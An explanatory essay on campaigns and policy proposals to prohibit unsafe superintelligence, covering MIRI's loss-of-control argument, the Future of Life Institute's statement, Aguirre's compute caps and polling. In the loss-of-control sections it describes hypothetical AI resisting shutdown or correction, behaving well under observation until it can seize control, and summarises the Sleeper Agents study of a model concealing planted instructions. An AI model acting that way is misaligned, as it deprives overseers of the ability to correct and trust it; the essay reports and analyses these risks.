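# Preventing unsafe superintelligence as a policy goal: what it covers and how advocacy groups define their mission

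## What it means to prevent unsafe superintelligence

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies openly aim to build it. A loose movement of campaign groups, researchers and legislators wants governments to forbid it, delay it or permit it only on strict conditions, and some developers have recently come to agree with parts of their argument. Their common worry is loss of control, which means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Many in the movement think that loss of control would kill everyone.

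They agree on little beyond that worry. They differ on what counts as superintelligence, whether a safe version would be welcome, and how long a restriction should last. Much of this disagreement is easy to miss because they use the same terms to mean different things.

### From Good's machine to the campaign definitions

The idea is about sixty years old. In a paper usually dated 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (Good, 1966). He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how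 to keep it under control". Good favoured building such a machine, and thought that human survival depended on doing so early. That line opens organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, which includes the remark about the last invention without the proviso.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "superintelligence" its standard modern meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among which he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. He left open whether it has experiences and what it runs on, which could be one computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single person at many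 tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* kept essentially the same definition and brought it to a wide audience.

Campaigners have since shifted the emphasis from cleverness to power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that has studied the control of advanced AI for two decades. Its paper *The Problem* defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". Good and Bostrom compared the machine with the cleverest individual, but MIRI's wording suggests a comparison with whole societies, since no individual has an army. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 goes further. According to the news site Common Dreams,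 it also classes any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity as superintelligence. A system that was superb at designing pathogens but poor at everything else might meet that definition, though it would not meet Bostrom's.

Superintelligence can be confused with two related terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and frontier AI. AGI is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence is well above that level. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The term is relative, so a frontier model one year may be ordinary the next. All three terms refer to systems with broad abilities. Stockfish, the top chess program, outplays every human but is neither an AGI nor a superintelligence, because it can only play chess.

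Experts disagree about how far apart AGI and superintelligence are, and a good deal of policy depends on the answer. MIRI expects superintelligence to follow quickly once AGI exists. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and connecting more chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times the computing power. An AI that can do AI research could also speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. MIRI cites the board game Go as a precedent, where within a year programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best.

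The Go precedent is good evidence that AI need not stop at the human level, but weaker evidence about how fast AI might pass it. A program can play unlimited practice games of Go, and each game has a clear winner. Running a laboratory or a company allows neither unlimited practice nor such a clear result. But if MIRI is right about the speed, a rule that takes effect only when superintelligence arrives will be too late. This is why groups whose stated target is superintelligence often ask for limits on today's frontier systems.

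### The Trump administration's other meaning

Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has had a second, much broader official meaning in the United States. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that month that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He also announced that US documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", saying that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Common Dreams reporter concluded from his remarks that he did not know the technical meaning. Casar replied the next day that experts were warning that superintelligence could kill countless people, and that the president wanted to encourage it. He was using the technical meaning, which was probably not what Trump meant.

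Trump signed the order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. Its full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The opening section justifies the change by citing the extraordinary capabilities of frontier systems, but the definition in section 3 does not require those capabilities. It gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning federal law already gave "artificial intelligence". According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, that meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, which includes spam filters.

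The order has little legal effect so far. It changes no statute, puts no duty on private parties and carries no penalty, according to *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Trump has gone further in public, posting in October that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. A binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking process and could be challenged on free-speech grounds, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

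The definition may change. The order gave the president's science adviser sixty days, until late November 2026, to draft a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities in the opening section, and only Congress could enact it. Meanwhile, a poll question about banning "super intelligence" could mean a ban on a hypothetical class of machine or a ban on all AI, including spam filters. The term is two words in the order, while most researchers write it as one, but both forms sound the same when spoken.

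### The loss-of-control argument

Plenty of dangerous technologies get regulation and not prohibition. The case for treating superintelligence differently rests on an argument that MIRI sets out at length, and that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can far exceed human ability, and will probably do so soon after matching it.
2. A system that can complete long and complicated tasks will behave as if it pursues goals, and will hold to them when obstacles arise.
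3. Present training methods cannot reliably determine what those goals are.
4. For almost any goal, a system is more likely to succeed if humans cannot switch it off or alter it, and if it commands more resources.
5. A superintelligent system would win a conflict with humans over control.
6. So anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods should expect humans to lose control of it, and probably to die.

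When MIRI says an AI system has a goal, it means only that the system keeps acting on the world in ways that bring about a particular outcome, whether or not it has wishes. The chess engine Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but it always plays to win and finds another plan when one fails. A system that could run a large engineering project for months would need the same persistence, because plans often go wrong. Companies are trying to build this capacity because it is useful.

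Engineers build a modern AI system by writing a learning procedure that adjusts the system until its outputs score well. The system can end up with goals they did not intend, and they cannot tell by inspecting it what its goals are. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which optimised humans for passing on their genes and produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat. Those tastes tracked good nutrition until people learned to make junk food. Researchers divide the difficulty into outer alignment, choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, and inner alignment, getting the chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem and holds that nobody has solved either.

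Engineers usually deal with this sort of ignorance by trial and error. MIRI responds that the most important test comes when a system first has a real chance to take over, and that a failure then may leave nobody to learn from it.

In considering who would win a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence, MIRI asks the reader to imagine at least a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, which amounts to about two hundred years of thought every week. MIRI concedes that experiments take time even for a fast thinker, but replies that such a thinker would plan more carefully, simulate more, and favour tiny machines or engineered microbes that can be tested quickly. This is a reasonable expectation about engineering, but no one knows how much of the two hundred years would be lost waiting for laboratory results.

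Sceptics most often reject the claim that the system would resist being switched off. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argues that a superintelligent machine would have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation, which animals have because they evolved it. Those who disagree usually accept that the machine would lack this instinct, but say it could resist anyway because it would not reach its goal if it were switched off or given a different one. Shutdown and correction are therefore obstacles to the goal, and a system that is good at getting round obstacles will tend to get round these too.

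That reply seems to me to beat the objection as LeCun states it, but it shifts the weight elsewhere.

The argument holds for systems that pursue an open-ended objective over long periods. A sceptic can still doubt that developers will end up with such systems, or can hold that training might instil a goal that includes accepting correction. MIRI cites some experimental evidence. In the "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a model secret instructions in training. By MIRI's account, the model kept them secret during evaluations and reasoned, incompetently, about when to lie. The experiment shows that a model can conceal an aim, but because the researchers planted the instructions, it doesn't show whether ordinary training produces aims that a model would conceal.

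Another objection, from economics, is that a superintelligence might keep humans around as trading partners, because under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage even a party that is better at everything gains from trade with a weaker one. MIRI answers that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it, just as people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

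People who accept the argument disagree widely about how large the risk is. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, among the most cited scientists in the field, has given an estimate of 10% within twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50%. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, once gave a range from 10% to 90%. None of these estimates was calculated, but they still shape policy preferences. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may want a pause while safety research catches up, whereas someone who puts it at 90% sees little value in anything short of a halt.

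### Two readings of "unsafe"

"Prevent unsafe superintelligence" is best taken as a label for a group of related aims. The phrase appears in neither MIRI's essay nor *About Us*, the self-description of ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain and the United States. It is ambiguous because "unsafe" could describe all superintelligence, as "deadly" does in "deadly cyanide", or only some of it, as "contaminated" does in "contaminated water".

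On one reading, "unsafe" describes all superintelligence, at least with present knowledge, and nobody should build any. ControlAI takes this view. Its staff write that "We do not know how to control AI vastly more powerful than us" and that humanity risks extinction if attempts to build superintelligence succeed. MIRI adds that the danger is the same whether the builder is a company or an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. But MIRI's position also depends on the current state of knowledge. It thinks that a safe design probably exists in principle, and wants no superintelligence "at minimum" until scientists agree that building one would not destroy humanity, which it says could take several generations of researchers. In its 2025 public statement, the Future of Life Institute also calls for a prohibition with conditions for lifting it.

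If "unsafe" describes only some kinds of superintelligence, policy should prevent those and allow the rest. I. J. Good's proviso that an ultraintelligent machine be docile suggests this reading. OpenAI's approach in July 2023 also fits it. The company admitted that it had no solution for steering a superintelligent AI and set up a team to find one, while it continued to develop more capable models. It disbanded the team ten months later, after a series of resignations. People who worry mainly about misuse also tend to read "unsafe" this way, because they would not object to a superintelligence controlled by the right people.

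A ban on all superintelligence and a ban on only the unsafe kind can have almost the same effect. Suppose a law lets a company build superintelligence once it has proved to a regulator that the system will be safe. If nobody can supply the proof, the law amounts to a ban. The two sides then disagree about whether any test could supply it. MIRI says none could, because a capable system with bad goals would behave well under observation until it had a real opportunity to pursue them, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety. Someone who trusts evaluations, monitoring and audits will think safe superintelligence can be identified and will consider a blanket ban wasteful.

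### Four questions, and the means on offer

A group's slogan seldom shows which of these positions it holds. That usually depends on what the group wants to prevent, what would end the restriction, who would enforce it, and how.

In its essay, MIRI proposes stopping progress towards superintelligence, not only the finished system. The restriction would be lifted if there were scientific consensus on safety. MIRI wants the international community to enforce it, because it thinks action by the United States and a few allies would not be enough. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch". Governments would track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut the work down if they chose.

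Other proposals combine several kinds of prevention. After the November 2026 midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes (2026) rightly treats these as three separate demands in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The pause would end once a review system was running, while the ban would last until Congress repealed it.

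The means of preventing unsafe superintelligence differ in whom they cover and how strongly they bind. A treaty binds the states that join it and depends on checking that they comply. A national ban covers only developers within that country's jurisdiction. A pause temporarily halts development above some level. A compute threshold defines that level as a number of arithmetic operations used in training (10^25 in the Sanders and Casar bill), which a regulator can count before anyone knows what the finished system can do. Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, but the threat is weak if the harm would destroy the courts that enforce it. Under deterrence, states threaten to sabotage a rival state's dangerous project or retaliate against it. Company standards are voluntary promises by developers,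 such as the internal controls and outside audits that six technology companies agreed to at the White House in September 2026. However, Arnold & Porter warn that a firm that breaks a public commitment may face legal action for deceptive practices.

### Tax law and the wording of a mission

American tax law also affects how a group words its aims. Most campaign groups in the United States take one of two legal forms, named after paragraphs of section 501(c) of the Internal Revenue Code. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return it may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of its activities. Because "substantial" is vague, a charity can instead choose a fixed limit on lobbying spending, which is up to a fifth of the budget for a small organisation and $1 million a year for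 the largest. A 501(c)(4) organisation, which exists to promote social welfare, may lobby without limit in pursuit of that purpose. It may also do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity, but its donors get no charitable deduction.

These rules define lobbying narrowly, as pressing legislators, or asking the public to press them, to back or oppose specific legislation. Research and public education generally don't count, and neither does simply warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Under the regulations for the dollar test, a treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representative begins negotiating it. A charity can therefore urge the president to seek an international ban without using its lobbying allowance, but it has to count what it spends asking supporters to back a numbered bill in Congress.

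The law thus encourages charities to make statements of danger and principle. MIRI, a 501(c)(3), calls for a worldwide halt in its essay but names no bill. ControlAI, a 501(c)(4) in the United States and a private company limited by guarantee in Britain, openly lists drafting bills for both countries and influencing policymakers among its work. Tax status cannot fully explain this difference, since MIRI regards national legislation as insufficient anyway. But a charity's vaguer wording is poor evidence that its aim is milder. Groups that want both tax-deductible donations and the freedom to lobby Congress often set up two bodies, a charity for research and education and a 501(c)(4) for campaigns, and the same people may then describe the same goal differently for each.

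## The Future of Life Institute's call for a conditional prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit with staff in the United States and Europe, released its thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It is probably the best-known call to prohibit superintelligence. By late July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

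The signatories are unusually varied. They include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is on the list with Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety, which organised its own letter on extinction risk in 2023, described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

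The signatories show that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, but they don't all oppose it for the same reason. A note above the statement lists economic obsolescence, lost freedom and dignity, threats to national security and possible extinction. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release for the launch, includes comments from signatories. Russell wrote about extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt described something very different from the superintelligence defined in the note. He complained of AI that imitates humans, grooms children and serves adverts, and said that this is what big technology companies mean by "superintelligence".

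### The thirty words

The signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Because the prohibition covers development, a company would violate it by training a superintelligence, even one kept in a sealed laboratory. This fits the fear of losing control, since a system could escape its developers before release.

The note defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release sets a lower bar, requiring only that AI outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at two thirds of such tasks would count under the release but not under the note. The note's definition has the better claim to be the agreed one because it appears next to the text that people signed.

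Neither definition covers the systems that come before superintelligence. Read literally, the statement would let a company keep training stronger models until the next one would be superintelligent. But the institute has argued that nobody can predict the capabilities of the next generation of models. If that is right, no company could tell in advance whether its next model would be superintelligent.

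The prohibition is "not lifted before" two conditions are met, scientific consensus and public support. This wording makes the conditions necessary but not sufficient, so governments could keep the prohibition even after both were met.

One condition is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Because of the word "will", agreement that a safe method exists would not be enough. Scientists would also have to agree that developers will follow it, and they might doubt that a company in a hurry would. On the natural reading, "controllably" also rules out a superintelligence that treats humans kindly but takes no orders from them.

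The statement has no procedure for deciding when a consensus exists. A government would have to choose whose opinions count. That choice could determine whether it finds a consensus, because many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that want to build superintelligence.

The other condition is "strong public buy-in", but it is unclear which public this means. It could be the population of the country where the developer works, or everyone the system might harm, which for a superintelligence means the whole world. Buy-in could mean a majority in an opinion poll, a vote in a legislature or a referendum. The call also has no provision for reimposing the prohibition if public opinion later turns.

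The call does not mention enforcement. It is also not addressed to anyone in particular, so it could equally lead to a national law, a treaty or an agreement among companies.

### Is it a ban?

In his comment for the press release, Russell wrote that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a request for adequate safety measures on a technology that, according to its developers, has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Few others put it so mildly. Bloomberg's headline was *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same press release that experts "want to ban it".

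Russell's comparison is fair up to a point. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe, and people don't generally consider that requirement a ban on medicine. The statement similarly puts the burden of proof on developers.

A drug company can win approval with its own trial data, but under the statement, a developer with excellent evidence about its own system would still have to wait for the scientific community to agree. Drug regulators also let companies develop and test a medicine before approval, whereas the statement would forbid development until its conditions were met.

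The larger problem for Russell's account is that the public buy-in condition is not a safety measure. Even if every competent scientist agreed that a proposed superintelligence would be safe and controllable, the prohibition would stand if the public refused it, perhaps because people did not want machines to do all the important work. "Conditional prohibition" is therefore a more accurate description than "safety requirement". And because the required consensus does not exist, a law that followed the text would start out as a ban.

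### What changed after the 2023 pause letter

The institute's general mission is much broader than the statement. *Our mission* describes the institute's aim as steering transformative technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". That aim covers nuclear war and biotechnology as well as AI, and someone who expected superintelligence to go well could fully endorse it.

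The institute's demands have changed over time. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's leading model) for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how to verify it, and that it called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one.

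The letter did not bring about the pause. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) again called for a pause on frontier training, and also for a moratorium on superintelligence lasting "at least 15 years". The moratorium would continue until developers could offer provable safety guarantees in proportion to the risk and the world had deliberated and consented.

The 2025 statement is much milder than that position. It drops the pause on frontier training. It requires scientific consensus instead of provable guarantees, and public buy-in instead of global consent. It also has no fifteen-year minimum, so a consensus reached in 2028 would satisfy the safety condition. The new demand is tougher only in comparison with the 2023 letter, in that it replaces a six-month pause with an indefinite prohibition.

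The statement is also easier to sign. The 2023 letter would have interrupted work at several companies within days. If superintelligence is still some way off, the 2025 text would not require a company to change anything today, and a signatory can go on using and even building today's models. This probably helps explain why the list of signatories is so broad. The 2025 text is not evidence that the institute has given up its stricter views. In March 2025 its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, was still referring readers to a separate page for the institute's official position, and his own proposals went well beyond the statement.

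### Aguirre's gates

Those proposals come from *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay published seven months before the statement. Aguirre wrote it in his own name and described it as compatible with the institute's position. The essay provides many of the mechanisms that the statement lacks.

Aguirre is concerned about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks in the world without much human oversight. Generality is a wide scope, including the ability to learn tasks the system wasn't trained for. Intelligence is competence, and it counts as strong when the system matches human experts at what it does best. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly competent but also narrow. Aguirre classes GPT-4 as general but weak in autonomy and intelligence.

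He uses "full AGI" to mean a system with all three properties at or above the highest human level. He thinks such systems could replace people wholesale and would lead to a superintelligence that nobody could control. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants, the fern could not understand what the company was doing. He wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which would have at most two of the three properties in strong form.

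To prevent superintelligence, he would limit the total computation behind any AI output to 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and the speed of a running system to 10^20 FLOP per second. He includes the speed limit because a system that thinks hundreds of times faster than its overseers may escape their control even if it is no smarter than they are. A cluster running at the maximum speed would reach the total limit in 10^7 seconds, or a little under four months.

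If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, or trains the smaller one to imitate it (distillation), Aguirre counts the large model's computation toward the smaller one's total. Otherwise a company could stay below the cap by splitting one big project into stages and counting each separately.

Developers would have to report their computation once it reached much lower levels, 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP per second. In early 2025, reaching that speed took about a thousand of Nvidia's common H100 chips, or about a hundred of its newest chips, which together cost about $5 million.

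Aguirre thinks governments could enforce all this because so few companies make the hardware. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips. Chips could be designed to run only while they keep receiving fresh permission, or to connect only to chips on an approved list. A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering a signed message, because no signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer can't come from far away.

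Aguirre would begin with the United States, where the executive branch would ask companies to halt any training above the cap. It could withdraw the request if other countries refused to follow. Registration and hardware rules would come within about a year. The United States, China and the other countries that host advanced chipmaking would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved, or raise it if something like a proof of safety became available. The agency and the states behind it would thus decide when to lift the prohibition.

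Below the caps, he relies on liability and licences. Anyone who builds or runs a system with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for the harm it does even if they were not at fault. The liability would also be joint and several, so every responsible company would be answerable and they would have to divide the damages among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that it used at least ten times less computation than the caps allow. Licensing would follow the same logic, and its main requirement would be a "safety case", a documented argument showing that the risk is acceptable.

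| Type of system | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one of them | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, controllability and a permanent kill switch |
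| Above either computing cap | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap |

Aguirre writes of closing the gates to both AGI and superintelligence, but his rules treat them differently. Only the caps amount to an outright prohibition, and a company could in principle get a licence for an AGI that stayed under them. He hopes that the liability would deter companies from building such a system until they could make it trustworthy, and he wants courts to have the power to halt dangerous projects.

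The prohibition's effectiveness then depends on the cap. Aguirre calls computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability and cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If frontier AI improved at that rate, after three years 10^27 FLOP would achieve what had originally taken nearly sixteen times as much computation. A cap that was never lowered would soon offer no protection, and Aguirre accepts that even a falling cap might one day stop working.

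### The polls behind the statement

The institute justifies its aim partly by public opinion, and it published a poll with the statement. For the poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" describes systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They also read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks, that supporters promise enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks.

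Sixty-four per cent of respondents did not want superhuman AI under present conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that humans can control it and make it safe. The 64% therefore includes both supporters of a conditional prohibition and people who want something stricter. The article also discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

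Tegmark overstated the figures when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He based this on the finding that only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. But 16% in all were content with the present course, including people who would leave development to normal business processes, and another 16% were ambivalent. Those respondents may not want a race, but most of them did not call for development to stop.

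Other answers suggest that many respondents had not thought the issue through. They could support more than one approach to advanced AI, and 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development while 64% backed an immediate pause until developers prove safety. The three most popular approaches included regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software, though governments treat those industries very differently. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was the most popular approach.

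The institute also reports that people who know more about AI are more cautious. Among those with high scores on a test of current AI capabilities, 72% opposed superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. However, the test is not neutral, because respondents scored points for answering that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and people who believe that are likely to be worried already. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development.

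The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a second survey four months later, questioned 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. In this survey, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development "can be done safely and controllably, with strong public support". This question follows the statement's wording much more closely than the 2025 question did, but it also invites agreement because safety, science and public support are all on one side. Another question asked voters to choose either an AI future with humans in charge, children protected and companies accountable, or one with fast progress and light rules, and 80% chose the first, which is unsurprising given how the options were described.

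The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites several independent polls that found similar attitudes, though they asked different questions. In April 2025, 69% of respondents told Quinnipiac University that the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and Pew Research reported that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. A YouGov poll in March 2025 found that 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. In the institute's own poll, 66% called possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. These two results are compatible, since people who think extinction is unlikely can still consider it a good reason not to build the technology.

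These independent figures support the claim that Americans distrust AI companies and want more regulation, but they don't measure support for prohibiting superintelligence. The evidence for that here comes from surveys the institute sponsored. Both surveys predate the White House order on "super intelligence", so the order's broader meaning of the term cannot have affected the answers.

### Children, hands and first dates

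The institute hardly mentioned superintelligence when it took its case to television. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced "Protect What's Human", a campaign of up to $8 million that began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026) put spending on television, streaming and online advertising in North Carolina at $1.2 million. The campaign's stated purpose was to reach people already affected by AI and to show politicians that they are out of step with their voters.

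One advert is about whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether they will value creativity when an app can imagine anything. Another praises the hands that built America and includes the line that a machine "can't take pride in a hard day's work". Combs reports in *'Protect what's human': Activists in $8m advertising blitz against AI* that it ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI". Neither Combs nor the institute's announcement quotes a line from the adverts about loss of control or extinction. The campaign's most prominent supporter is Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son.

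The adverts and the statement are connected. Aguirre's essay presents the replacement of people as a single process that begins with jobs and companionship and ends with control of civilisation. On that account, a chatbot that befriends a child is an early stage of the process, and a superintelligence that runs the economy is a late one.

The remedies are still quite different. A state could meet much of the demands in the adverts by forbidding companion chatbots for children, which wouldn't slow any company's progress towards superintelligence, and a prohibition on superintelligence would leave every companion chatbot on the market. The campaign may win the institute supporters and allies in state politics, but a voter who responds to the advert about first dates has not endorsed the institute's thirty-word statement on superintelligence.

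*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March, combines the two sets of concerns. Hardin (2026) recounts in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* that the institute organised the declaration with a coalition that drafted the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The declaration contains 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty and corporate accountability. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America endorsed it. So did ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign against superintelligence directly.

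One principle deals specifically with superintelligence and repeats the 2025 statement with small changes. The prohibition now lasts "until" the conditions hold, which suggests that meeting them would be enough to end it. The principle also requires consensus only that development "can" be safe, whereas the 2025 wording was "will". On a strict reading, both changes make the prohibition easier to lift, though the drafters may just have wanted plainer English.

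Another principle, stricter than anything in the statement, would bar developers from designing AI systems that can replicate themselves, resist shutdown, control weapons of mass destruction or "autonomously self-improve". This rule would apply to systems well short of superintelligence and includes no conditions for lifting it. A government that adopted the declaration in full would therefore restrict recursive self-improvement more strictly than superintelligence itself.

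Most of the document covers other subjects, such as labels on AI-generated content, data rights and the denial of legal personhood to machines. Some supporters saw it as a starting point. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, wrote in its endorsement that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy.

### Too vague to act on?

Critics made the same complaint about the October statement, and more sharply. Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that signing was easy only because nobody had to say what the prohibition would involve. He thought a serious prohibition would need global coordination, since otherwise somebody would build superintelligence anyway, and that the coordinating body would hold almost unchecked power. The safety clause troubled him most. He would have kept quiet about a declaration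 that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but he could not see how researchers could establish that it was safe if they were forbidden to develop it.

Tegmark, who later debated Ball on a programme hosted by Liron Shapira, replied that people may call for a rule before they can define its terms. He argued that campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before settling who counted as a child or what counted as labour. Other defenders added that a shared declaration lets people find out how many others agree and then work out a policy. The note above the statement likewise gives its purpose as creating "common knowledge" of opposition to a rush to superintelligence.

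That is a convincing defence of publishing the statement, but the comparison with child labour is less convincing. Reformers could point to children working in mines and factories, and only borderline cases were difficult. No superintelligence exists to point to, and until a late stage, the work that might produce one looks like the work that produces better coding assistants, so the definition determines whether the rule affects a few experiments or the whole industry.

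One possible answer to Ball's question about research is that scientists could study control in weaker systems and try to prove results that would carry over to stronger ones. This is roughly what Aguirre means by mathematical guarantees. Whether such results would carry over is disputed. If they would not, the consensus condition might never be met, which would make the conditional prohibition permanent without anyone having argued for that.

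Aguirre's essay partly addresses the concern about concentration of power. Regulators would deal with a handful of chip companies and large computing clusters, and could count operations without seeing anyone's data or models. But he grants that at the national level his scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". He also expects that as hardware gets faster, the scheme would come to cover smaller clusters and perhaps single chips. Ball's concern would therefore become more serious over time, because the cap has to keep falling to stay useful.

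The essay shows that the institute's leaders had a definite plan before they published the statement. But the signatories endorsed only the thirty-word statement, not the 10^27 FLOP cap, and Bannon, Rice and Prince Harry would be unlikely to all accept the same cap, agency and liability rules. Others have since tried to write the detailed rules that the statement lacks, including MIRI in a draft treaty and legislators in a pair of American and British bills.

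## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed international agreement

In November 2025, a month after the Future of Life Institute released its statement, four MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that would put such a prohibition into practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on training, computer chips and research, and explains how rival governments could check each other's compliance. The researchers don't expect governments to sign it soon, but hope it can serve as "an end goal for AI governance".

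### From building superintelligence to halting it

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's own account, its original purpose was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, the opposite of its current aim. Over the next three years, Yudkowsky came to think that giving such an AI humane values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment.

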